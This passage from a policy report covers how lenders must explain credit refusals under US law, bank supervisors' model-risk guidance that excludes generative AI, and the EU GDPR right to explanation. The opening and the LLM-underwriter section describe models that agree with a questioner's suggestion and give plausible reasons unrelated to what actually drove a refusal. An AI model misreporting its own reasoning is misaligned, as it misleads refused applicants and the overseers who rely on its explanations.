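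An LLM is easier to hold to account than a loan officer in one respect. A tester can give a model the same file twice with one sentence changed, and repeat this thousands of times, whereas a loan officer would probably notice the repetition. Questioning the model is a poor substitute for such tests. When Mehta asked models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes 99.4% of the time. This doesn't show that they had better self-knowledge than the shoppers, because the prompts did contain a hint and the question suggested the answer. A model that tends to agree with whoever is asking would have scored just as well.

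## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The reasons an American lender gives for refusing credit must be accurate as well as plausible. This requirement comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating against women and extended in 1976 to cover race, religion, age and other traits. The details are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011. A lender must send an adverse action notice when it turns down an application, closes an account, worsens an account's terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

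### What the notice must contain

The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that the lender can either include its reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. If it does the latter, she has 60 days to ask for the reasons, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

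The lender must give specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. It can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the regulation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. Each reason must accurately describe a factor that the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, because it seems unrelated to repaying a loan. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without stating whether the applicant moved too recently.

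A lender can lawfully give its reasons as a list of three or four nouns, as long as they name the actual reasons it refused credit.

For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to identify the reasons for a refusal, both dating from 1982. The lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Either way, it picks the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the group's average. Any other method is acceptable if it gives substantially similar results.

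The clerk who refused the applicant with 470 points used another method, subtracting her points from the maximum for each factor. This put credit utilisation first and the age of her accounts second. Suppose that people who only just pass average 110 points for utilisation and 105 for account age. She has 90 and 70, so she is 20 points short on utilisation and 35 short on age, which puts age first. Comparing her with all applicants, using the averages from the SHAP example, also puts age first. All three methods give the same two reasons, so a notice with two reasons would comply. A notice with four might not, because the clerk would have to add payment history, on which she did better than the average applicant. Subtracting from the maximum is therefore not always a lawful way to choose reasons, even with a scorecard.

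When a person makes the decision without a scoring system, the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed in the file. Many lenders use both scoring and human review. If an applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons come from the score. If her score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal and an underwriter then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages.

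The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a second notice when a lender relies on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. The lender must disclose that it used the report, give any credit score it used, and list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. The law also covers employers, landlords and insurers. The two notices often share a page, but the FCRA list can't replace the ECOA reasons, because it explains the bureau's score and the lender may have refused for another reason. The applicant's rights can also depend on where a record came from. In an example from PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), a lender that receives rental history in a consumer report must identify the company that supplied it.

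### Three positions in five years

In 2020 the CFPB tried to reassure lenders who wanted to use machine learning. Its blog post *Innovation spotlight* argued that uncertainty about the rules might be slowing adoption, and noted that the rules already allowed some flexibility. Lenders didn't have to explain how a factor related to creditworthiness, and they could write their own reasons instead of choosing from an official list. The post also invited companies to test new kinds of notice under policies that offered some legal protection.

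Two years later, under a different director, the CFPB took a stricter position. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), known as Circular 2022-03, it said that ECOA does not permit lenders to use algorithms so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. It added that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence. The CFPB noted that Congress wanted the notices because lenders who must explain a refusal are less able to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their finances or correct a mistake.

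In an endnote, the CFPB addressed methods that explain a model's decisions after the fact. Because these methods only approximate the model, a lender that uses one must be able to validate its accuracy, and the CFPB thought this might be impossible for less interpretable models. Its concern is close to Rudin's objection, although the CFPB allowed that a lender might be able to prove its method sound.

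Circular 2023-03, which the Federal Register (2024) reprinted, applied the same standard to wording. Many lenders tick boxes on Regulation B's sample forms, which list common reasons, but the CFPB warned that ticking the closest box is not enough if it isn't the real reason. If a model refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule, even if the lender treats profession as a guide to future income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the notice should name the kind of shop or goods. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission had already accused the card company CompuCredit of cutting limits for customers who used businesses such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

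The CFPB also put a note at the top of the 2020 post calling it an "incomplete description" of the law, but the post and the circular disagreed less than the note suggests. The post had recommended flexibility for models whose variables and key reasons are known, and had treated the accuracy of explanation methods as an open question. The circular was about lenders who don't know the reasons, and nothing in the post had allowed those lenders to guess.

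The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025; the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page confirms the date for Circular 2022-03). They were among 67 documents withdrawn together, according to the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group (NCLC, 2025). The CFPB gave three reasons for the whole batch: it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding guidance. It said some of its guidance had gone beyond the law, but did not single out either circular. It also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

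### What still binds lenders

The withdrawal of the CFPB's circulars in May 2025 left the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary unchanged. Those three impose legal requirements on lenders, while the CFPB had described its circulars as general statements of policy that impose none on anyone outside the agency. None of the three has an exception for complicated technology, so a lender that can't identify its principal reasons for refusing credit still breaks the same rule as before. Consumer lawyers can also still present the circulars' reasoning to a judge, as NCLC advises them to do.

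The 2022 circular may slightly overstate the regulation, which forbids refusing people credit without accurate reasons but does not forbid any kind of model. A lender could argue that it may use an opaque model to approve some applicants if a scorecard decides the rest. But an applicant rejected by both has arguably failed both stages, and the commentary's rule on combined systems would then require reasons from the opaque model too.

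The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 but left the provisions on adverse action notices unchanged, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), has an effective date of 21 July. It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, and states that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court to vacate the rule, and the case was pending when NCLC wrote in mid-2026.

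As Wachter and colleagues expected, statistics across many applicants reveal systematic bias better than reasons for single decisions do. An applicant refused credit because of "school attended" cannot learn from the notice whether that factor works against Black applicants, because finding out requires comparing thousands of files. Disparate-impact claims were the main legal use for such comparisons. They remain available for housing loans under the Fair Housing Act and for other credit under some state laws, but the CFPB no longer accepts them under ECOA. A second 2026 rule narrows the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). With these changes, exposing discrimination depends more on individual notices, which are badly suited to it.

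The CFPB looks unlikely to enforce the notice duty for now. In the notice withdrawing the circulars, it pointed out that state attorneys general and other federal agencies have overlapping powers. Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* describes the bureau's current interest as "debanking", or banks' alleged refusal to serve people for discriminatory reasons, and says it has committed to avoiding novel legal theories. The bank supervisors are showing more interest. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported that the Federal Reserve had warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, and that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had a new framework to help its examiners review AI.

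### The Earnest settlement

The clearest recent enforcement came from Massachusetts. On 10 July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, the state's attorney general announced that Earnest, a private company that makes and refinances student loans, would pay $2.5 million. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) presents this as a bias case, which it mostly was. But the agreement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, also includes the allegation that Earnest sent inaccurate notices, in breach of ECOA and therefore of the state's consumer protection law. Earnest denied all the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

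According to the attorney general, Earnest's staff chose reasons for a refusal from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out educational factors, although the company's models used the applicant's type of degree, the rank of her school and the school's average rate of loan default. When the real reason wasn't on the menu, the employee picked another. Circular 2023-03 had warned against this use of a checklist, and the problem had little to do with opaque technology. The model for refinancing student loans had begun as a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen, so the company could have used it to identify the right reason.

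Another allegation does concern opacity. Earnest used a model to generate reasons for refusals, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the application, without any insight into how it had reached that decision. Any reason the employee gave would have been a guess, and so would any reason an LLM gave in the same position, though the LLM's would have been more fluent.

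The $2.5 million settlement covers all the claims, including that the school default rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest automatically refused non-citizens without a green card, so it doesn't show how much of the sum relates to inadequate notices. Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for underwriting and to validate each reason on every individual notice. It must also document its algorithmic decisions and keep the records for four years. These terms go further than the 2022 circular, which allowed any model whose reasons the lender could establish. However, the agreement doesn't define "interpretable" and binds only Earnest.

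If the 2026 rule survives, a federal claim that the school default rate had a disparate impact would no longer fit the CFPB's reading of ECOA. The case's other claim, that the notices were inaccurate, would be as strong under federal law as it was in 2025.

### What lenders use

Most of the models at issue in consumer lending are statistical scores rather than LLMs. Some are traditional, and others are built with machine learning, which finds patterns in past loans that nobody specified in advance. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes current practice. FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, wrote it with large banks in a working group that the Comptroller's office had convened. American banks have used machine learning against fraud for decades but have been slower to use it for deciding who gets a loan, partly because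 of the rules on notices and model testing. Some are now adapting their procedures so that they can use it for lending decisions. The framework has a chapter on finding and wording the reasons for a refusal, which suggests that banks using these models take the duty to explain refusals seriously.

Lenders mostly consider payment history, credit utilisation, the length and mix of a person's borrowing, and recent applications. Some add data from bank accounts. All of this is tabular data, on which LLMs have no obvious advantage. The LLMs that AlMarri and colleagues tried on LendingClub's loan records did worse than a conventional model.

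LLMs are easier to use for tasks surrounding the credit decision than for the decision itself. They can pull figures from payslips and bank statements, answer customers' questions, and turn a list of reason codes into a readable letter. Lenders are more likely to use them to assess applications in small-business lending, where much of the evidence is in contracts, accounts and business plans, and in foreign markets where few borrowers have a credit file. Reliable counts of lenders that let an LLM make the decision are hard to find, and it would be wrong to treat the practice as common.

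The boundary may not hold, though. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* argues that investors, cloud companies and executives who want to look innovative drive adoption more than customer demand does, so firms often build AI into underwriting and pricing before they understand its effects. In its survey of 4,073 American adults in late 2025, three quarters had some concern that financial companies' AI might be biased or treat people unfairly, and only 8% thought that current laws protected them adequately. The 8% figure measures public confidence more than the adequacy of the law, since few respondents can have known what Regulation B requires.

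### The same applicant and an LLM underwriter

Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with an LLM. The model reads the credit report and bank statements of the applicant who scored 470, along with her letter explaining that she ran up her card balance on a hospital bill. It rejects her application. The lender can write much of the notice as easily as before.

| Part of the notice | Scorecard | LLM underwriter |
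|---|---|---|
| The refusal, the lender's details and the statement of her rights | Standard text | Standard text |
| The credit report, the bureau's score and its key factors | Come with the report | Come with the report |
| Factors the lender considered | Four lines on the card | Anything in the file, including wording |
| Principal reasons | Her points compared with average points | No points to compare |
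| Proof that the reasons are right | Repeat the sum | Rerun the model on many altered files |

The FCRA half is unaffected because it describes the bureau's score, which a separate model produced. But it could mislead the applicant, since it would list factors that lowered her score when the score may have had little to do with the refusal.

The ECOA half is difficult because both of the commentary's methods need a score for each factor, and the LLM returns only a decision. It is also unclear which rules apply. The 2026 commentary classes any system that fails certain statistical criteria as "judgmental". That definition is meant to determine which systems may use an applicant's age to predict risk, but if it also applies to notices, an off-the-shelf LLM is probably judgmental, as human underwriters are. The reasons must then relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision",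 but no person made the decision. A lender might argue that the model reviewed the whole file, so any item in it can be given as a reason. That reading would make the rule worthless, and the lender would still have to show that the items it chose were the principal reasons.

The lender's easiest course is to prompt the model for its reasons, but these may not be what determined the decision. The experiments with altered loan files showed that a model can cite the same debts whether it approves or refuses, and leave out the sentence that changed its decision. It might say that her utilisation was too high and her accounts too new, which are sensible reasons and happen to match the scorecard's, even if something else led to the refusal. A lender that copies the model's answer into the notice is doing what Earnest's staff allegedly did with the menu, except that the lender has no way to notice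 when the answer is wrong.

Suppose the model refused her because her letter was clumsily written, but the notice gives the reason as "insufficient explanation of card balance". As in the profession example from Circular 2023-03, the notice gives a respectable general reason in place of the specific one. An accurate notice would have to name her writing style, which Regulation B would allow, as it allows "age of automobile". No lender would want to send that notice, because it would give her reason to ask whether the model penalises people who learned English as adults. Congress intended the notice rule to make lenders drop factors they would be embarrassed to name, but a lender can only do so if it knows about the factor.

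An LLM's refusal may also have no principal reason. A scorecard with four lines always has a largest shortfall, but an LLM might refuse credit because fifty passages in a file each pushed it slightly towards refusal. A notice could then name four of those passages accurately and still explain very little of the result. The commentary's advice to stop at about four reasons assumes that a few factors account for most of the decision.

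The lender could look for the reasons by hiding or rewriting parts of the file and running the model again. This is the most defensible way to explain an LLM's refusal, but the lender would have to pay for all the runs and choose what to compare the applicant's letter with. The commentary settled that question for scorecards in 1982 by naming two groups of applicants to compare against, but nobody has settled it for free text.

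A lender that uses an LLM only for difficult cases still has to explain the LLM's part in a refusal. FinRegLab gives the example of a lender that approves everyone with a score of 700 or more, refuses everyone below 600, and reviews the rest more closely. If an LLM does that review and the applicant is refused, the notice must include reasons from the LLM's review as well as from the score.

A lender can keep the notice lawful by limiting what the LLM does. If the LLM only fills in the scorecard's four entries, the old comparison with average points still works. The notice can also stay lawful if the LLM only drafts the letter, as long as the reasons come from the scorecard and somebody checks that the LLM hasn't replaced "credit utilisation" with something vaguer, like "your overall financial profile".

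### The argument that complex models approve more people

Lenders reply that simple models refuse many people who would have repaid. About a quarter of American adults have little or no traditional credit history, according to FinRegLab, and about 12.5% could not get a score from the most common systems in 2020. Low-income people, young adults and households of colour make up a disproportionate share of them. The CFPB made the same argument in its 2020 post, using older estimates of 26 million adults with no credit record and another 19 million with too thin a record to score. An interpretable scorecard can give these people a faithful reason for refusal, "insufficient credit history", but it is no use to them because they can't get a history without getting credit.

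The best-known supporting figures come from Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning. In 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart a letter stating that it did not intend to take action over the company's model. In results the CFPB published in 2019, the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16% lower. Upstart supplied these numbers itself, and the traditional model lacked Upstart's additional data, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model's complexity. Extra data, such as a record of rent paid on time, could also be added to a simple scorecard.

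More complex models are often little more accurate on tabular data, as Rudin's contest entry and Selbæk and Hammer's tests suggested. Even a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot to a bank with millions of customers, but it may not benefit the people lenders cite when they argue for complex models. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) applied machine learning to American mortgage records and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from it. FinRegLab accepts part of this concern, noting that models trained on past lending can perpetuate its gaps.

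New kinds of data can also exclude people from credit. Earnest's use of school default rates allegedly hurt Black and Hispanic applicants, and the Federal Reserve's warning was about rent and employment records, the same data that could help someone without a credit file. The effect on access depends on how the lender uses the data, which is easier to check with an interpretable model.

The argument from access therefore supports using new data more strongly than it supports using complex models, and it supports using LLMs least. Upstart's results and the mortgage study's both came from machine learning on structured data. A lender that replaced a conventional model with an LLM like those tested on the LendingClub records would predict repayment less accurately and could no longer derive the reasons it must give applicants it refuses.

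## Bank supervisors' model guidance and its exclusion of generative AI

A refused applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down. The bank's validators, who test models built by other staff, and government examiners want to know whether a model is sound enough to use for lending. Banks address that question through model risk management, the process of testing, documenting and challenging the models they rely on. For fifteen years, American banks organised this work around a document known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, federal supervisors replaced it with guidance that excludes generative AI, including LLMs.

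### What supervisors expected from 2011

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) wrote SR 11-7 after the 2008 financial crisis. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, banks had relied on complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress, and too few independent people had questioned the results.

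The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) sets out three core parts of validation. Evaluating **conceptual soundness** means reviewing a model's design and the evidence for its methods and variables, including whether they fit published research. On the four-line scorecard, a validator would ask why credit utilisation is worth up to 180 points and the age of accounts only 140, and look for repayment records that justify the difference. **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the bank expected 4% of borrowers with 520 points to default and 9% did, something is wrong with the scorecard. **Ongoing monitoring** checks that the model still works as customers, products and markets change, and that it is still used only for its intended purpose.

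All of this depends on what the supervisors called "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They need the competence to find a fault, an incentive to report it, and enough influence to make others act on it, for example by delaying a launch.

SR 11-7 did not prohibit opaque models, and outcomes analysis works as well on them as on a scorecard because it needs only predictions and results. But loans can take years to default. Until enough of them have, a bank has to rely more on its reasons for thinking the model makes sense, which are much easier to give for a scorecard. The supervisors also wanted documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand its operation, limitations and main assumptions. A few pages can do that for a scorecard, but for a neural network a bank can describe little more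 than the training data and the tests.

Banks that could not use one of the validation tools had to compensate, for example by limiting the model's use or also relying on other models. Opaque models were therefore allowed, but they took more work to justify.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, issued a joint replacement. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2 and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes it as a shift towards a more flexible approach based on principles. The main differences between the 2011 letter and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) are these:

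| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to size and complexity | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates | The same, but only if "complex"; simple arithmetic and fixed rules don't count |
| Conceptual soundness | Design, evidence and consistency with research | Theory for some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking for others |
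| Review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Documentation | Enough for an outsider to understand the model | "Adequate", with continuity and repairs as examples of its use |
| Failure to follow it | Banks "should ensure" that their policies are consistent with it | No supervisory criticism |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

The change to conceptual soundness matters most for explanations. Interpretability measures presumably include after-the-fact methods like SHAP. Benchmarking, which means comparing a model with other models, was a tool for ongoing monitoring in 2011 and can now replace an examination of the model's theory. This makes it easier to validate machine-learning models, whose variables and weights nobody chose on theoretical grounds. But benchmarking is weaker evidence than examining the theory, because a benchmark that compares only outputs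 would miss the problem in Rudin's rearrest example, where two models agree for different reasons.

The new definition also seems to exclude scorecards whose points a lender's staff chose by judgement, because they are arithmetic with no statistical theory behind them. A scorecard whose points came from a regression has a theory behind it, but a bank could dispute whether a card with only four lines is "complex". The guidance therefore covers only the statistical and machine-learning models that fall between the simplest tools and LLMs. Leaving out the simplest tools is reasonable, since anyone can check them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models, along with its appendix on compliance.

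The guidance still describes effective challenge in much the same terms as before, and a bank should still normally validate a model before using it. But an urgent business need can now justify using it before validation, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. In 2025, the OCC had already told small banks that its guidance did not require annual validation.

Examiners will not criticize a bank for ignoring the new guidance. Under a footnote, they can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. A missing validation report is no longer a fault in itself, so an examiner has to connect it to a practice that endangers the bank or breaks the law.

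### The footnote on generative AI

In another footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving." Agentic AI systems take actions, such as sending a payment, as well as producing text. Other AI models remain in scope. The agencies add in the same footnote that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

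The agencies thus set the scope of the guidance by type of technology, not by how hard a model is to understand. A credit score built from thousands of decision trees is also opaque, but the guidance covers it. If a bank replaced it with an LLM that read the same data and returned a probability of default, the guidance would no longer apply, even though the LLM would be harder to inspect. Banks have little reason to make that switch, given how poorly LLMs did on the LendingClub records, but they have more reason to use LLMs on documents.

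### An LLM that summarises loan files

Suppose a bakery applies for a $400,000 loan with an 80-page file of accounts, tax returns and contracts. An LLM summarizes the file in one page, which a credit officer reads before deciding. The summary omits a lease clause that allows the landlord to end the tenancy in eight months.

The 2011 guidance probably didn't count the summariser as a model. Its definition allowed qualitative inputs, such as expert opinions, but required quantitative output, and the summariser produces prose. A footnote said that banks should still put qualitative approaches outside the definition through "a rigorous control process". The new guidance leaves the controls to the bank's own risk management. For a plain summary, the difference between the two texts is fairly small, because the bank has lost an explicit instruction to be rigorous but never had a clear duty to validate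 the tool as a model.

If the LLM also put a risk grade from 1 to 10 at the top of the page, that grade would be a quantitative estimate, so the 2011 guidance would very likely have applied in full. The bank would have needed evidence that the grading method was sound, a comparison of past grades with defaults, a review at least once a year, and an independent person with the power to stop the tool. Because an LLM can grade the same file differently on different days, the bank would also have had to deal with that inconsistency. The 2026 guidance excludes the summary with or without the grade.

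A careful bank would test the summariser anyway. It could take 300 old files, ask experienced officers to list the facts that mattered in each, and count how often the LLM omitted one. If it found no omissions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. At 20,000 files a year, that would be up to 200 decisions made without an important fact. The test measures how often the tool fails, which the bank needs to know to decide whether to use it. It does not explain why the lease went missing, so the bank can't tell in advance which files are at risk. Requiring a page reference for every statement would help the officer check the summary, but she would still have to open the file to find omissions.

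If the bank does no testing and the bakery defaults, an examiner can't fault the bank for departing from the guidance. She could still argue, perhaps after the bank has made the loans, that lending on thousands of unchecked summaries is an unsafe practice. Her authority to do so doesn't depend on whether an LLM counts as a model.

### Caution or a gap

Defenders of the exclusion think the agencies were right not to write fixed rules for a technology that changes so fast. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes this case and adds that existing risk management expectations still apply to these tools. According to the article, supervisors designed SR 11-7 to reduce the risk of using bad models, while in the new guidance they also recognise the risk of not using them. The American Bankers Association, a trade group, welcomed the guidance as making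 room for responsible innovation.

The old framework fit LLMs badly because supervisors wrote it for statistical models that give the same output each time. Even the 2026 text would be hard to apply to a vendor's LLM, because it recommends that banks understand the design and development data of the models they buy, and the developers of leading LLMs disclose little of either. A bank that followed this advice literally might have had to give up useful tools, including some that read documents more carefully than a tired employee does.

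The opinion article that recalled the origins of SR 11-7 agrees that the framework didn't fit and that the OCC was right to remove it, but argues that the agency should have provided a replacement. According to the article, examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and challenges its generative AI, so the bank has to have an answer without knowing what they will accept. The problem is worse for agents. SR 11-7 assumed individual models, each with an owner and a validator, but when one agent's output becomes another's input, an error can spread through the whole process before anyone sees it.

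*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state attorneys general wanted Congress to increase oversight, while federal agencies had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance. The most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee also wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. That demand is mainly about cyberattacks, but the policies would also affect an examiner worried about loan summaries.

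The critics' argument is stronger, largely because the new guidance is so mild. The case for leaving LLMs out is strongest when rules are binding and could force banks to abandon them. But a bank faces no criticism for departing from the 2026 text, so including LLMs would have put little burden on banks. The agencies could have applied the general principles, such as independent challenge and a clear statement of purpose, and said that the detailed methods were unsettled. Banks had asked for something closer to that. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) urged the government to clarify how existing model guidance applied to AI, and to take an "innovation-centric" approach. Banks now know that the guidance doesn't apply to generative AI, but they still have to work out what does.

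### The promised request for information

When the OCC announced the new guidance, it said the three agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has also called for a review of whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026).

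The request was still only planned on 9 July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The request's detailed questions therefore can't yet be compared with the gaps in the guidance. The agencies issued a similar request in March 2021, covering governance, controls, and the difficulties and benefits of adopting AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021). Such requests collect opinions before an agency decides whether to act, and they impose no rules, as The Daily Record (2026) pointed out.

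In June 2026, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cited unnamed sources who said that US regulators were questioning banks about their use of AI, in writing and in conversation, but were "not yet being prescriptive".

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap on its own by announcing a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). A recent executive order gave the name "super intelligence" to the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, so the term includes ordinary LLMs. The framework is mostly about generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already deals with the others, and it covers their use in credit decisions (OCC, 2026).

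The framework suggests classifying each use by the possible consequences of failure, the system's autonomy and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafting. The principle is sensible but hard to reconcile with the April guidance, which had excluded a whole class of models because of their technology.

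Explainability is only one of about ten factors that a bank could consider when it classifies a use under the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Others include reversibility and data sensitivity. The framework also states that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, and that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. These include the duty to give refused applicants accurate reasons.

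The bakery's summary is a difficult case for this approach because it looks like internal drafting, which the OCC treats as low-risk, but the officer's decision may depend entirely on it. The framework also distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. The credit officer is in the loop, since nothing happens until she has read the page, but she can't catch the missing lease unless she also reads the file. A bank that wanted her approval to count as a control would need to give her time to read at least a sample of the files.

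Examiners may use the framework, but Morrison Foerster notes that it creates no new expectations for banks. The OCC issued it alone, so it is not a joint position of the three agencies. Banks now have a list of topics that supervisors might ask about their LLMs, but no standard they must meet.

### Supervisors who took another route

State supervisors have given their examiners more guidance. In September 2026, their umbrella group published questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers for inspecting banks' AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Many of these banks are far below the $30 billion threshold in the federal guidance, and small banks are especially likely to rent an LLM that they have no staff to test.

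Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve has also supported a firmer line. An earlier American Banker article, *Regulators say they have the tools to address AI risks*, reported his view that an AI tool must be explainable if a bank uses it for lending or underwriting. He also rejected the excuse that a bank had not understood what another company's system was doing on its behalf.

CRA describes approaches abroad to the risks of models and AI as "increasingly divergent". The American agencies could have adopted the compromise in the Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, which accepts less explainability in return for better performance and added safeguards. In the bakery example, the summariser would stay within the supervisors' guidance, and the bank could keep using it without explaining every omission. To justify the model's opacity, the bank would have to show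 that the LLM does better than the alternatives, report how often it leaves out something important, and limit the damage from those omissions, perhaps by having a second person read the full file for any loan above a certain size.

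## The European right to an explanation of automated decisions

In the United States, a lender must give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a computer made the decision. The European Union's main rule applies only to decisions that a computer makes alone, but it covers much more than credit. Under the GDPR, the data protection law that has applied since 2018, a bank, employer or phone company that leaves such a decision to a computer must tell the person affected something about how the system works. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant explaining that person's own case. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, largely settled the question in 2025, in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract.

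### Two articles and a recital

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people can still demand that a human step in, give their point of view and contest the decision. The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, must uphold these rights.

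A right to an explanation isn't on that list. It appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which courts use to interpret the law but which creates no duties. The nearest binding provision, Article 15(1)(h), lets people ask a controller whether it makes automated decisions about them and, if it does, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decisions' significance and expected consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to give the same information in their privacy notices.

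In 2016, Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman predicted that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi (2017) argued that it did not. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a particular decision. They argued that Articles 13 and 14 can require only the general kind, because a privacy notice goes out before there is any decision to explain. They read Article 15 the same way because it uses the same words, including "envisaged" consequences, which implies consequences still to come. They also noted that lawmakers had considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but left it in the recital.

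Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles (2017) replied that information is "meaningful" only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation are separate. If a system always follows the same rules, anyone who knows the rules and her own data can work out why she got her result.

They were clearly right about scorecards, because the applicant with 470 points needs only the table and her own figures to deduce her refusal. The argument is weaker for an LLM. A bank could truthfully tell her that the model learned from huge amounts of text and was instructed to judge whether borrowers would repay, but she could not deduce her refusal from that. It therefore matters a great deal for LLMs whether the law entitles her to an explanation of the individual result.

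### When a score is a decision

Article 22 seems easy to avoid, because a credit agency can say that it only calculates scores and the bank decides, while the bank can say that one of its employees made the decision. In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused a loan to a woman in Germany, who then asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

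The Court of Justice rejected this division of labour in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would have the information but no duty to give it to her, while the bank would have to explain a calculation it had never seen. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to object before it protects them.

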